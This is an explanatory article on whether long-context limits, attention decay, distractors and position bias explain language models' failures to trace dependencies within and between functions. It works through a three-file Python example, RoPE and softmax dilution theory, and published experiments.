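# Do long-context limits and attention decay stop language models from tracking dependencies within and between functions?

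## What it means to track a dependency in code, and what could go wrong

A computer program consists largely of functions, which are named blocks of instructions that take in values, work on them and usually return a value. One piece of a program depends on another when a change to the second can alter what the first does. Programmers routinely trace these dependencies, whether to find out where each number in a wrong invoice total came from or to look for a security hole by checking if text typed by a stranger can reach the database.

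Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of this work, and they make mistakes. A common explanation is that a model can take in only so much text at once and makes poor use of text far from the point it is working on, so it loses track of how one function affects another. That may well be right in some cases, but it combines several different faults that need different remedies.

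### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each often a short word or part of one. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) estimates that a token is about four characters. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own output. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which input may fill at most 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of a million tokens for a model released in September 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

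At each step, the model draws on the tokens it has already read, giving each an attention weight based on similarities it learned in training. The weights add up to one, so a larger weight for one token leaves less for the rest.

### A three-file example

The program below has three files. One holds a setting, one holds a function that enforces it, and one holds a function that places an order.

```python
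# config.py
LIMIT = 50

# store.py
from config import LIMIT

def cap(n):
    return min(n, LIMIT)

# order.py
from store import cap

def place(n):
    n = n + 10
    return 2 * cap(n)
```

`place(45)` returns 100. The first line of `place` raises 45 to 55. `place` then passes 55 to `cap`, which returns 50, the smaller of 55 and `LIMIT`, and `place` doubles it. A reader who misses `LIMIT` doubles 55 instead and answers 110.

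Getting to 100 takes four dependencies:

| Dependency | Where it runs | Kind | Answer from a reader who misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigned variable | from `n = n + 10` to `cap(n)`, both in `place` | intra-procedural | 90 |
| Argument | from `cap(n)` in `place` to the `n` of `cap` | inter-procedural | none, since `cap` has no value to work on |
| Shared constant | from `LIMIT = 50` in `config.py` to `min(n, LIMIT)` in `cap` | inter-procedural | 110 |
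| Returned value | from `return` in `cap` to the doubling in `place` | inter-procedural | 110 |

An intra-procedural dependency stays within one function. An inter-procedural dependency runs between functions, through a call, an argument, a returned value or something they share. Both terms come from program analysis, the study of how to work out a program's behaviour from its text. *Interprocedural Program Analysis*, a course page from Lund University, classes an analysis as interprocedural if a change to the body of one subroutine can influence its result for another. The example meets this test because rewriting `cap` to return `n` changes the result of `place(45)` from 100 to 110, even though `order.py` is unchanged.

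Analyzing each function alone and assuming the worst about every call is rarely precise enough, according to Møller's *Static Program Analysis*, the slides of a course at Aarhus University. Here it would show only that `place` returns twice some unknown value. Møller lists three things an analysis must handle at a call: the parameters, the returned value, and the caller's own variables, which have to survive the call. The last is easy to overlook. `place` and `cap` each have their own variable named `n`, so nothing `cap` did to its `n` would change the one in `place`.

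CodeQL, GitHub's commercial tool for searching code for security flaws, makes the same distinction between local data flow, within one function, and global data flow, which also crosses between functions and through object properties. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, local analysis is fast and precise enough for many searches, while global analysis typically takes more time and computing power.

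A call graph maps which functions call which others. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of functions with an arrow from one to another whenever some call in the first resolves to the second at run time. Leaving aside Python's built-in `min`, the example has a single arrow, from `place` to `cap`. `config.py` does not appear because it contains no function. So a perfect call graph would lead a reader only to `store.py`, and the reader would still have to notice the name `LIMIT` there and look it up.

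### Far apart and many steps apart

The definitions of `place` and `cap`, as written out above, are within about 50 tokens of each other. In a large repository, with the contents of every other file in between, they could be 500,000 tokens apart. A reader would still have to go from `place` to `cap`, and from `cap` to `LIMIT`. This is a multi-hop problem, meaning that a reader has to follow several links in turn and can find each only from the one before. Here, `order.py` doesn't mention `LIMIT`, so a reader starting there has to find `cap` first.

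The number of links can also grow while the distance stays small. Ten three-line functions, each passing its result to the next, fit in a few hundred tokens, but tracing from the first to the last takes nine hops.

Links inside one function can be long. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models, and points out that meaningful relationships in code need not correspond to distance in tokens. It gives two functions in which 1,099 and 1,486 tokens separate two linked occurrences of one variable. One function assembles an image-recognition network and the other charts the risk of an investment portfolio. The first line of the network function records the starting time, which the program does not use again until the second-to-last line, where it prints how long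 the job took. This link is very simple but long, and it stays inside one function, whereas the path from `place` to `LIMIT` crosses two file boundaries in a few lines.

Some dependencies are hard to track at any distance. CodeQL, a code analysis program, has no attention mechanism or context window, but GitHub says its difficulties still include calls whose targets are unknown until the program runs and aliasing, where two names refer to the same object.

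Dynamic dispatch is the usual source of the unknown targets, because the method that runs depends on an object's type at run time. Li and colleagues give an example from a Java program in which a method called `close` calls the `close` method of another object. The code declares that object as a `Directory`, a general type, but at run time it is either a `FileDirectory` or a `ZipRODirectory`, depending on whether a path leads to a folder. The correct answer for the run in question was `ZipRODirectory`, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the ten models they tested, answered `Directory`. Programs in the benchmark average roughly 40 to 60 lines.

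Inheritance adds to the difficulty because a class can use methods defined in its parent class, so the code that runs may not be in the class a reader has open. Suppose `cap` were a method of a class `Store`, and a class `BulkStore` inherited everything from `Store` except the limit, which it set higher. The line that calls `cap` would look the same for both, so a reader would have to find where the program created the object to know which limit applies.

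Aliasing, where one object has more than one name, is harder to notice. If the limit were stored in a settings object, and another function lowered it to 40 through a different name for that object, `place(45)` would return 80. Searching for the object's usual name would not find the line that changed the limit. Because of problems like these, no algorithm can work out the exact call graph of every program from its text alone.

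### The claim, and four ways to get 110

Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a typical version of the claim in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a survey of how models go wrong when they look for security flaws. They argue that as the input grows, attention becomes uneven, critical information fades, and models do not reliably preserve relationships across functions. For this they cite a 2024 experiment by Liu and others on the "lost in the middle" effect, which tested models on documents and lists of keys, so extending the result to functions and calls is an inference. *AOCI* (2026), a proposal for indexing large codebases, makes much the same claim about reasoning across files.

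In *CTX-Coder*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that real code far exceeds the range that current methods can process effectively. They say the functions within three steps of a call chain can total 600 to 900 lines. Even at a generous 20 tokens a line, 900 lines come to 18,000 tokens, less than 2% of a million-token window. If a model with such a window fails on that much code, the cause is not that the code doesn't fit.

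So the claim needs splitting. Suppose a model answers 110 for `place(45)`. There are at least four ways it could have got there.

The capacity explanation is that the code does not fit in the model's context window. If `config.py` falls outside the window, the model can only guess at `LIMIT`. Such failures do happen. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* used a window of 32,000 tokens, which was enough for self-contained programs but often too small for whole repositories such as the GNU utilities. One of its two formats also needed about three times as many tokens as the other for the same code, so a program could fit in the window as input but overflow it as output. Capacity failures should disappear when the code fits, so many people have hoped that larger windows would solve the problem. *CodeCompass* (2026), a paper on coding agents, disputes this hope, which it describes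 as "the whole codebase fits".

The distance explanation is that the code fits in the window but lies too far away. `config.py` is in the input, 400,000 tokens back, and has almost no influence on the answer. One possible cause is attention decay, a fall in attention weight as the gap between two tokens grows. Another is a preference for certain places in the input, such as the beginning and the end. *FocuSFT* (2026), which proposes a training method against such problems, warns that material in the middle may be effectively invisible to a model even when it fits comfortably in the window. If distance is the cause, the model should answer 100 more often and 110 less often when `config.py` is moved next to `store.py`, with the same files and total length. Researchers call a change in accuracy from such a move a position effect.

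A distractor is text or code in the input that the task does not need. It can take attention weight away from the relevant tokens just by being there, wherever those tokens are, which is called attention dilution. It can also mislead the model by resembling what the model needs. For example, a test file might set its own `LIMIT = 500`. A model that uses this value computes the smaller of 55 and 500, gets 55, and answers 110. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) describes both effects together, with attention spreading over too much code and irrelevant or similar material easily distracting the model. Distraction failures should increase with the amount of irrelevant code, or with its similarity to the relevant code, even if the relevant files stay the same distance apart.

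Finally, the model may have all the relevant code in front of it and still not work out the link. For example, it might double 55 instead of the 50 that `cap` returned. If this reasoning explanation is right, failures should persist in short, clean inputs and become more common as the number of links rises or as the links involve dispatch and aliasing. Ding and colleagues write that asking a model to reason step by step helps mainly with flaws inside a single function, and that the benefit drops sharply once a flaw takes three or more hops across functions. This finding fits the reasoning explanation better than it fits their remarks on attention, because each hop is a link and a three-hop path can be very short.

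The answer is 110 in all four cases, so a wrong answer on a long input does little to identify the cause. Putting 100,000 tokens of unrelated code between `store.py` and `config.py` doesn't help much either, because it increases both the distance and the distraction. It is better to vary them separately. Shuffling the files changes the distances but not the total length. Placing the extra code ahead of all three files keeps the gaps between them the same, but it pushes all three further from the start, which could affect a model that favours the beginning of its input.

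*Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) lacked such controls. It found that models built poor call graphs and maps of data flow, and that worked examples in the prompt did not help. Among other possible explanations, it suggested that the models may lack the ability altogether or may still struggle with longer prompts. A shorter prompt would fix only the second problem.

More than one of these explanations can be true. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asked models which files a test function causes to run, first with a 20,000-token pool that included irrelevant files and then with those files removed. Removing them improved precision, but the models still missed many of the right files, which suggests that distraction and weak reasoning both contributed. The causes may also compound. A model that can barely connect `place` with `LIMIT` in fifteen clean lines would pass a test on those lines alone,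 but it may lose the connection when any other text is added.

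## What attention does with distance: the theory

The distance explanation rests largely on the claim that attention weights decay, and the distraction explanation on the claim that they are diluted. The formula for the weights supports dilution more directly than decay.

### How a model computes a weight

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which run the same calculation side by side with different learned settings. Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, has 16 heads in every layer. Within a head, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query (roughly, what would be useful at this position), a key (what this token has to offer) and a value (the content to pass on). The head then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including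 i:

```
score    a(i,j) = (q_i · k_j) / √D
weight   w(i,j) = exp(a(i,j)) / [exp(a(i,1)) + ... + exp(a(i,i))]
output   y_i    = w(i,1) v_1 + ... + w(i,i) v_i
```

The dot product q · k multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when they point the same way. Dividing by the square root of D, the number of entries in each vector, keeps scores from growing with vector size. The second line, called the softmax, makes every score positive and scales the results so they add up to one. The sum stops at token i because of the causal mask, a rule that hides later tokens from earlier ones.

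Suppose the current token is the `LIMIT` inside `min(n, LIMIT)`, and three tokens are visible to it, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An exponential is never zero, so every visible token gets some weight, however irrelevant it is. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a token that scores 2 higher than another always gets 7.4 times the weight. If scores fell linearly with distance, weights would therefore fall exponentially.

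### How position gets into the score

The attention formula does not depend on a token's position. Many models, including the Llama and Gemma families, add position information with rotary position encoding (RoPE). *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) explains how RoPE works.

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. With the usual settings, the fastest pair turns one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and comes full circle in just over six tokens. The slowest turns about a ten-thousandth of a radian per token and needs roughly 60,000 tokens. One number, the base (10,000 by default), sets all the speeds. Pair k turns base^(−2(k−1)/D) radians per token.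 The model then takes the dot product of the rotated queries and keys as before.

In the fastest pair, RoPE turns the arrow of a query at position 100 by 100 radians and the arrow of a key at position 97 by 97 radians, which adds 3 radians to the angle between them. At positions 5,100 and 5,097 it still adds 3 radians. So the score depends on what the two tokens are and how far apart they are, but not on their absolute positions. Each pair contributes the product of its arrows' lengths times cos(φ + m·g) to the score, where m is the distance between the tokens, g is the pair's speed and φ is the angle between its arrows before any turning.

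In the three-file example, pasting a long licence notice above all three files therefore does not change the first layer's scores between them. Scores in later layers may change, because the vectors used to compute them may already contain information from the notice.

### A ceiling that falls

The inventors of RoPE argued that it makes attention fade with distance, and their argument rests on an upper bound. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, give it in a form that comes to this:

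```
|score at distance m| ≤ C × (|S_1| + |S_2| + ... + |S_P|)
```

P is the number of pairs, and C depends on the query and key. S_n is the sum of n arrows of length one, where the k-th arrow is at an angle of m times the speed of pair k. When the distance m is zero, all the arrows point the same way, so |S_n| is n. As m grows, they point in different directions and partly cancel.

For example, in a toy head with vectors of eight numbers and a base of 10,000, the four pairs turn at 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The ceiling is 10C at distance zero and about 4.4C at 1,000 tokens.

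But the bound can fall with distance without the score falling. With C equal to 1, the score could be 2 at both distances, or it could rise from 1 to 4. The bound also limits the score's absolute value, so a key that scores −8 at close range would have to rise to at least −4.4 at a distance of 1,000, which would raise its weight. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), a paper on models that read images as well as text, quotes the bound and describes cancellation as "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay". It concludes that a model gradually attends less to an image as its answer gets longer. That may happen, but the inequality doesn't establish it.

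### Does the score itself fall?

Men and colleagues prove something more useful than the bound. They ask how much better a similar token scores than a random one, where "similar" means that the key equals the query plus a little noise. If the entries of the vectors are independent and have the same spread σ, the expected advantage at distance m is 2σ² times the sum of cos(m·θ_i) over all pairs, where θ_i is the speed of pair i. In the toy head the sum works out like this:

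| Distance (tokens) | Speed 1 | Speed 0.1 | Speed 0.01 | Speed 0.001 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 0.86 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.86 | −0.84 | 0.54 | 1.13 |
| 3,000 | −0.98 | −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.99 | −1.83 |

Each pair helps the matching token score higher until the pair has rotated too far, after which its contribution is close to noise. At 3,000 tokens the sum is negative, so a random token should on average outscore the matching one. Real heads have far more pairs and a smoother curve, but the matching token eventually loses its advantage in them too.

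The remedy is a larger base, which slows the turning. Men and colleagues calculated the smallest base that keeps the sum from going negative: about 27,000 for a context of 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000, 7.8 million for 128,000 and 510 million for a million. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000 and a context of 4,096 tokens, is below this minimum, while Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, with a base of 500,000 and a context of 8,192, is well above it.

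Men and colleagues also tested the idea by training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens, with a context of 4,096 tokens and a deliberately small base of 100. It could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 for 32,000 tokens with various bases, its ability to predict the next word hardly changed, but its accuracy at finding a particular sentence dropped sharply when the base was below the calculated minimum. A model can therefore do well on next-word prediction, the standard training measure, and still fail to retrieve information from its context. They warn that the bound is loose, since stacked layers can carry information further than one layer reaches.

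Two papers from 2026 reach similar results. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* finds that the expected score falls roughly with the logarithm of distance, because the share of dimension pairs that have rotated far enough to matter grows as ln m / ln base, where m is the distance in tokens. With a base of 10,000, that share is half at 100 tokens and three quarters at 1,000. *CoPE* attributes the declining preference for similar tokens mainly to the slowest-rotating pairs.

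Barbero and colleagues dispute the claim that RoPE inherently makes attention decay with distance. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its largest weight at exactly that distance. They construct this key by rotating it in advance so that RoPE aligns it with the query at the chosen distance and misaligns it at others. They also prove that if queries and keys are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the expected score is zero at every distance and so does not decay. They argue that the original argument for decay considers only query-key pairs that start out aligned, and ignores misaligned pairs whose score can rise with distance.

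These theorems don't conflict. The advantage that Men and colleagues calculate is the average score of a similar token minus that of a random one, and the Gaussian result concerns only the random one. With vectors centred on zero, the random token's average stays at zero while the similar token's average falls toward zero as distance grows. The specially turned key is ideal for a head that finds the previous token, and Barbero and colleagues found such heads in Gemma 7B, using the fastest-rotating pairs. It is much less useful for finding `LIMIT`, which might be 12 tokens back in one program and 400,000 back in another, because that requires matching on content at any distance.

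To match tokens by content, Gemma 7B seems to rely on the slowest-rotating pairs, which had by far the largest query and key entries on average. But these pairs still rotate, and at a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, a query and key that start out aligned are at right angles when they are about 15,700 tokens apart, so the pair adds nothing to the attention score. Barbero and colleagues proved that such pairs cannot stay reliable over long contexts, and found that 2-billion-parameter models improved when they removed the rotation from some of the slowest ones. They reject the idea that decay explains why RoPE works, but agree that RoPE can harm long-range matching by content.

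### What trained models do on average

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) fed encyclopaedia text to small models and measured the attention weight on tokens 5 to 95 places back, averaged over all heads and layers. Between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, the average fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. The decline was exponential at first and levelled off after 40 or 50 tokens.

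Of the three models, only the LLaMA model uses RoPE. GPT-2 and OPT learn a separate vector for each absolute position, and GPT-2's attention falls most steeply with distance, so RoPE's rotation can't be the whole cause. Much of the fall may just reflect text in which the next word depends mostly on the last few words.

The range is also very short, at 95 tokens, or perhaps ten lines of code. Because the curve levels off, it is unsafe to extend the early slope to 100,000 tokens. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based on earlier measurements, an exponentially decaying ceiling on weights at all distances, excluding the first few tokens. The logarithmic result for RoPE would give a gentler curve. If the score falls by c·ln m at distance m, the weight falls as m to the power −c, so when c is 1, increasing the distance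 tenfold cuts the weight to a tenth.

Averaging over all heads also hides the few that use distant text. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a study of distracting passages in long inputs, found that only about 1–2% of heads were responsible for retrieving relevant text. In a model with 1,000 heads, that is ten or twenty, too few to change the average much. *Dynamical Kernel Attention* (2026) found a similar concentration in a small model whose heads decay at eight fixed rates, with reaches from 1 token to about 3,160. Removing tokens more than 512 places back from one head at a time showed that all the benefit of distant text came through the two slowest-decaying heads, mostly in one layer. Average attention weight can therefore fall steeply with distance even in a model where a few heads can match content far back.

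The same experiment suggests that some decay is useful. Doubling every head's reach made the small model fail beyond 1,024 tokens. Cutting the reach let it handle longer inputs but made it slightly worse at every length.

Some of the attention weight on distant tokens carries no information. Models commonly put a large share of their attention on the first token or two, regardless of what those tokens are, a pattern called an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya measured this effect unintentionally when their sampling at a distance of exactly 100 sometimes landed on the first token, and the LLaMA model's average weight rose to 3.7 times its level at distance 5. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), a head that puts its weight on a sink is in effect attending to nothing. With sinks excluded, 17.3% of the remaining weight went to function tokens at least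 65 places back, so the heads in that study still gave substantial attention to distant text.

Sinks also help explain why a model can't simply be run on inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes queries and keys as two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. Most scores are therefore negative, and a sink with a score near zero gets the most attention unless another token matches strongly. Beyond the training length, rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap, and ordinary tokens get positive scores that draw attention away from the sink. The head then outputs a mixture of irrelevant content when it should contribute almost nothing. In this respect, the capacity limit comes partly from training, and adding memory wouldn't remove it.

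### Dilution, with numbers

Competition needs no assumptions about rotation. Suppose one relevant token has a score d higher than each of n competitors, which all have the same score s. Its weight is

```
exp(s + d) / [exp(s + d) + n·exp(s)] = e^d / (e^d + n)
```

This expression does not include distance, so moving `config.py` next to `store.py` would not change the weight. Deleting half the other files would raise it considerably. The weight is one half when e^d = n, so the required lead is d = ln n.

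| Competitors n | Weight when d = 10 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 9.7 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

In this table, a head with a fixed lead of 10 works well on a few files but is nearly useless on a million tokens. The lead needed grows very slowly, though, and going from 16,000 competitors to a million takes only about 4 more points of score. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves the general result that when m distractors come within Δ of the target's score, the target's weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)), and that the lead that guarantees a fixed weight in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It also finds that a model can't do much to make up for dilution by writing out its thoughts before answering, unless one of those extra tokens first puts substantial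 weight on the target.

Assuming that all competing tokens score equally understates the problem. *The First Drop of Ink* measured the scores of distracting passages and found that each token of a hard distractor added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token of an easy one. At that rate, 47 tokens of misleading text compete as strongly as about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The experiment used prose, but the stray test file with its own `LIMIT = 500` would be a natural example of a hard distractor in code.

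A longer context contains better accidental matches, even without deliberate look-alikes. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) bases its theorem on this effect: if the relevant token's advantage is bounded, the highest competing score will eventually match the relevant token's score as the number of candidates grows. If the competing scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 16,000 would typically be about 4 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9.

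Since the required lead grows like ln n, one remedy is to scale all the scores in proportion to ln n. A lead that was constant then becomes c·ln n, its exponential becomes n^c, and the weight becomes 1/(1 + n^(1−c)), which approaches 1 as n grows if c > 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in inputs of up to a million tokens to dilution. It examines a rescaling of this type and a blunter alternative, shortlisting a few documents and excluding the rest from the softmax.

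*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports what such scaling does to a model's answers. One of its tests asks for a value stored under one of several keys, and another, variable tracking, requires following a value through a chain of assignments. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Input length | Key lookup, unscaled | Key lookup, scaled | Variable tracking, unscaled | Variable tracking, scaled |
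|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 92 | 98 | 17 | 19 |
| 32K | 4 | 97 | 5 | 18 |
| 64K | 0 | 83 | 0 | 21 |

At 32K, scaling restores lookup almost completely, but it only returns variable tracking to its 16K level, where the model followed fewer than one chain in five. Dilution explains the sharp drop between 16K and 32K on both tests, but not the poor variable tracking at 16K. Tracking `n` through `place` is closer to variable tracking than to lookup.

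### The pull of the first token

The causal mask has its own effect, which builds up over layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this effect in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* by treating attention as a network of paths that carry content from earlier tokens to later ones.

For example, suppose three tokens each give equal weight to themselves and every token before them. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third each of tokens one, two and three. The second token's vector is half token one and half token two, while the first token's vector still comes only from itself. The first token therefore accounts for 61% of the third token's vector after two layers and 79% after three. Its share grows because it has the most paths through the layers to the third token, even though no head gives it extra weight.

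Wu and colleagues prove that in a simplified network, made of attention alone with one head per layer, the first token's share tends to 100% as layers are added. Relative position encodings, such as RoPE and explicit distance penalties, counter this by favouring nearby tokens within each layer. The total effect is a trade-off between recency and the accumulated advantage of early positions. Content in the middle may have neither advantage, which fits the drops that experiments have measured there in long inputs. If so, the order of files in a repository pasted into a prompt would matter even if no file were especially far from the question.

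Some models reduce computation by using sliding-window attention, in which each token sees only a fixed number of the tokens before it. Anything beyond the window gets a weight of exactly zero, which ordinary softmax attention never gives to a visible token. Content from beyond the window can still reach a token indirectly, passing through intermediate tokens over successive layers. With a window of 4,096 tokens, content from 400,000 tokens back would need at least 98 layers. Each intermediate token would also have to preserve the value of `LIMIT` before anything in the text had shown that it would be needed. Sliding-window models have failed in tests on code.

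### Built in or learned?

Changing a trained model's position encoding without changing its learned weights is one way to find out how much of the weakness is built in. In *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide every position by a factor between 1 and 2 that differs for each layer. With a factor of 1.5, two tokens 3,000 places apart get the rotation normally used for a gap of 2,000. Trying every combination of factors would take too long, so they require the factors to follow a smooth curve with four control points. A genetic algorithm searches for better curves, testing each on a few hundred examples with the answer at the beginning, middle or end. The search takes three to four hours on four H100 processors.

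On a test that asks for the value paired with one of 50 random keys, average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 92.1% for Vicuna-7B and from 54.0% to 75.8% for StableBeluga-7B. When the answer was 60% of the way through the input, StableBeluga's accuracy rose from 16.6% to 56.2%. A change in geometry alone recovered much of the information these models had seemed to lose.

The details make the result less general. For Vicuna, shrinking distances by the same factor in every layer already reached 89.0%, so tailoring the factor to each layer added little. On questions about ten documents, the gains were 3.7 points for Vicuna and 1.7 for StableBeluga. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model with a context window of about 130,000 tokens, scored 95.0% on 150 keys without the method and gained almost nothing from it. Its training had evidently removed most of the weakness that the method corrects, at least for lookups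 at this length.

Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *OctoLong*, work on the training data instead. They suspected that distant text seldom helps a model predict ordinary long documents, so they counted the tokens that became much easier to predict with all the preceding text than with only about the last 2,000 tokens. Such tokens made up 0.87% of the total in books and 1.82% in code from single repositories. A model that ignored distant text would therefore predict most of this material almost as well.

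Their pipeline raises the share of context-dependent tokens in the training data to about 7%. It starts from 92,000 Python files in about 12,000 repositories, finds the functions and classes that each file uses, and looks up their definitions, which may be in another package, with a language server, the program behind the "go to definition" command in a code editor. It then repeats the process on those definitions, for up to ten steps or 128,000 tokens, and writes out the result with the deepest dependencies first and the original file last.

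Paul and colleagues mixed 6.2 billion tokens of this material into a training set of about 50 billion, and used it to extend Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They also raised the RoPE base from 1 million to 10 million, which happens to clear the minimum of 7.8 million that Men and colleagues calculated for that length. To isolate the effect of the data, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model on an equally large conventional mixture:

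| Test | With cross-repository code | Conventional mixture |
|---|---|---|
| LooGLE V2 code (call graphs and version differences) | 29.9 | 26.4 |
| LongCodeQA (questions about repositories) | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| RepoQA (finding a function from its description) | 64.8 | 61.6 |

The gains are consistent, and Paul and colleagues found them especially large on the call-graph questions. The comparison is imperfect because the two mixtures also differ in other ways. The conventional one had three times the share of books and about a fifth of the share of academic papers. Even with better training data and a suitable base, the model still got most of the first test wrong.

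These results suggest that the architecture makes long-range attention harder and that training largely determines whether a model can overcome this difficulty. Softmax always makes relevant tokens compete with irrelevant ones, and with RoPE a content match always weakens at some distance. But the RoPE base, the margin by which a relevant token outscores irrelevant ones, and the number of heads devoted to distant text all depend on choices that developers can change. Researchers have also fine-tuned models on call graphs, which tests learning without relying on long inputs.

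### What weights leave out

All of this concerns how much weight a token gets, but a model's answer also depends on how it uses the token's content. Dangal and Shakya tried to separate weight from use by adding a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help to carry context forward. The bonus raised the weight on these tokens by 16–24%, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances cancelled out losses at longer ones. A larger LLaMA model did slightly worse, though that result rests on two runs. They confirmed the increase in weight only at a distance of five tokens, so the experiment is weaker evidence about long distances.

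Their other argument is weaker. They gave models four similar facts about invented names and tested whether the right name beat the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded 84.0% of the time and the smaller LLaMA 58.5%. They conclude that the rate of decay does not predict retrieval, but OPT's attention also falls less, so this ranking is what we would expect if it did. The stronger evidence is that both models improved as the target moved away, from about 36% at ten tokens, while average attention weight fell. The greater distance also spread the facts further apart, so crowding among similar facts may have reduced accuracy more than distance did.

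Gao and colleagues also show that a model may need only a small part of the total attention weight. They restricted each head to about 128 tokens: the first eight, the latest 32 and the highest-scoring ones in between. On conversations averaging about 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B answered 67.7% of questions correctly with this restriction, compared with 67.3% with full attention. Low weights on nearly all tokens therefore don't indicate a problem, as long as the few tokens that matter are among those kept.

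A model also doesn't need a direct link between two distant places. Gao and colleagues point to evidence that the vectors for tokens in the middle of a text come to include the meaning of earlier tokens as they pass through the layers, so later tokens can draw on a nearby summary. In the three-file example, an early layer could copy the value 50 into the vector for `LIMIT` inside `cap`. A later layer processing the call in `place` could then get the value from `store.py`. The answer would still be 100 even if the attention weight from `order.py` to `config.py` were practically zero in every layer.

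The causal mask makes this relay depend on the order of the files. If `order.py` comes first, its tokens can never receive information from `store.py` or `config.py`, so the model has to combine the pieces at the end, when it reads the question. Placing the deepest dependencies first, as Paul and colleagues do, allows the relay to work. The simplest form of the relay also needs at least one layer per link, so a long chain of calls could exhaust the layers even if all its functions fitted on one page.

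## Experiments on long text and graphs

In 2023, Nelson Liu and others gave language models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. They varied that document's position and measured the models' accuracy. The models were most accurate when the document was near the beginning or end of the stack and least accurate when it was in between. This U-shaped pattern became known as "lost in the middle", after the paper's title.

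The design isolates the effect of position well because only the order of the documents changes. But the task is a lookup, so a model that has found the right document has little left to work out, whereas a reader who has found `cap` still needs to find `LIMIT` and do the arithmetic. Models have also become much better at lookups since 2023.

### One fact in a long text

The standard lookup test is the needle in a haystack, which hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes recent scores on this test as near perfect. Chroma makes a database that AI applications use to select text for a model's input, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with long inputs. But its experiments are large and fairly careful. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and with the needle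 at 11 positions, making 194,480 calls in total.

In one experiment, Chroma varied how closely the needle resembled the question. The question was about the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and Chroma wrote eight needles that answered it, some in nearly the same words and others more loosely. In short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the loosely matched needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell for all the needles, but faster for the loosely matched ones. Moving the needle among the 11 positions made no notable difference, so the U-shaped curve did not appear on this task.

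This is fairly good news for code, where many links depend on an exact match. The call `cap(n)` and the definition `def cap(n)` share a name, so the definition is an easy needle to find. A question such as "where does the program restrict the size of an order?" is harder, because the relevant code, `min(n, LIMIT)`, shares no words with it. Chroma cites an older test, NoLiMa, made up of such cases. For example, the model must say which character has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum.

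Chroma also added distractors. The needle was a classmate's advice to write every week, while one distractor gave a professor's advice and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four together lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. For a programmer who asks what calls a function, no answer is better than a wrong one because it at least prompts a search.

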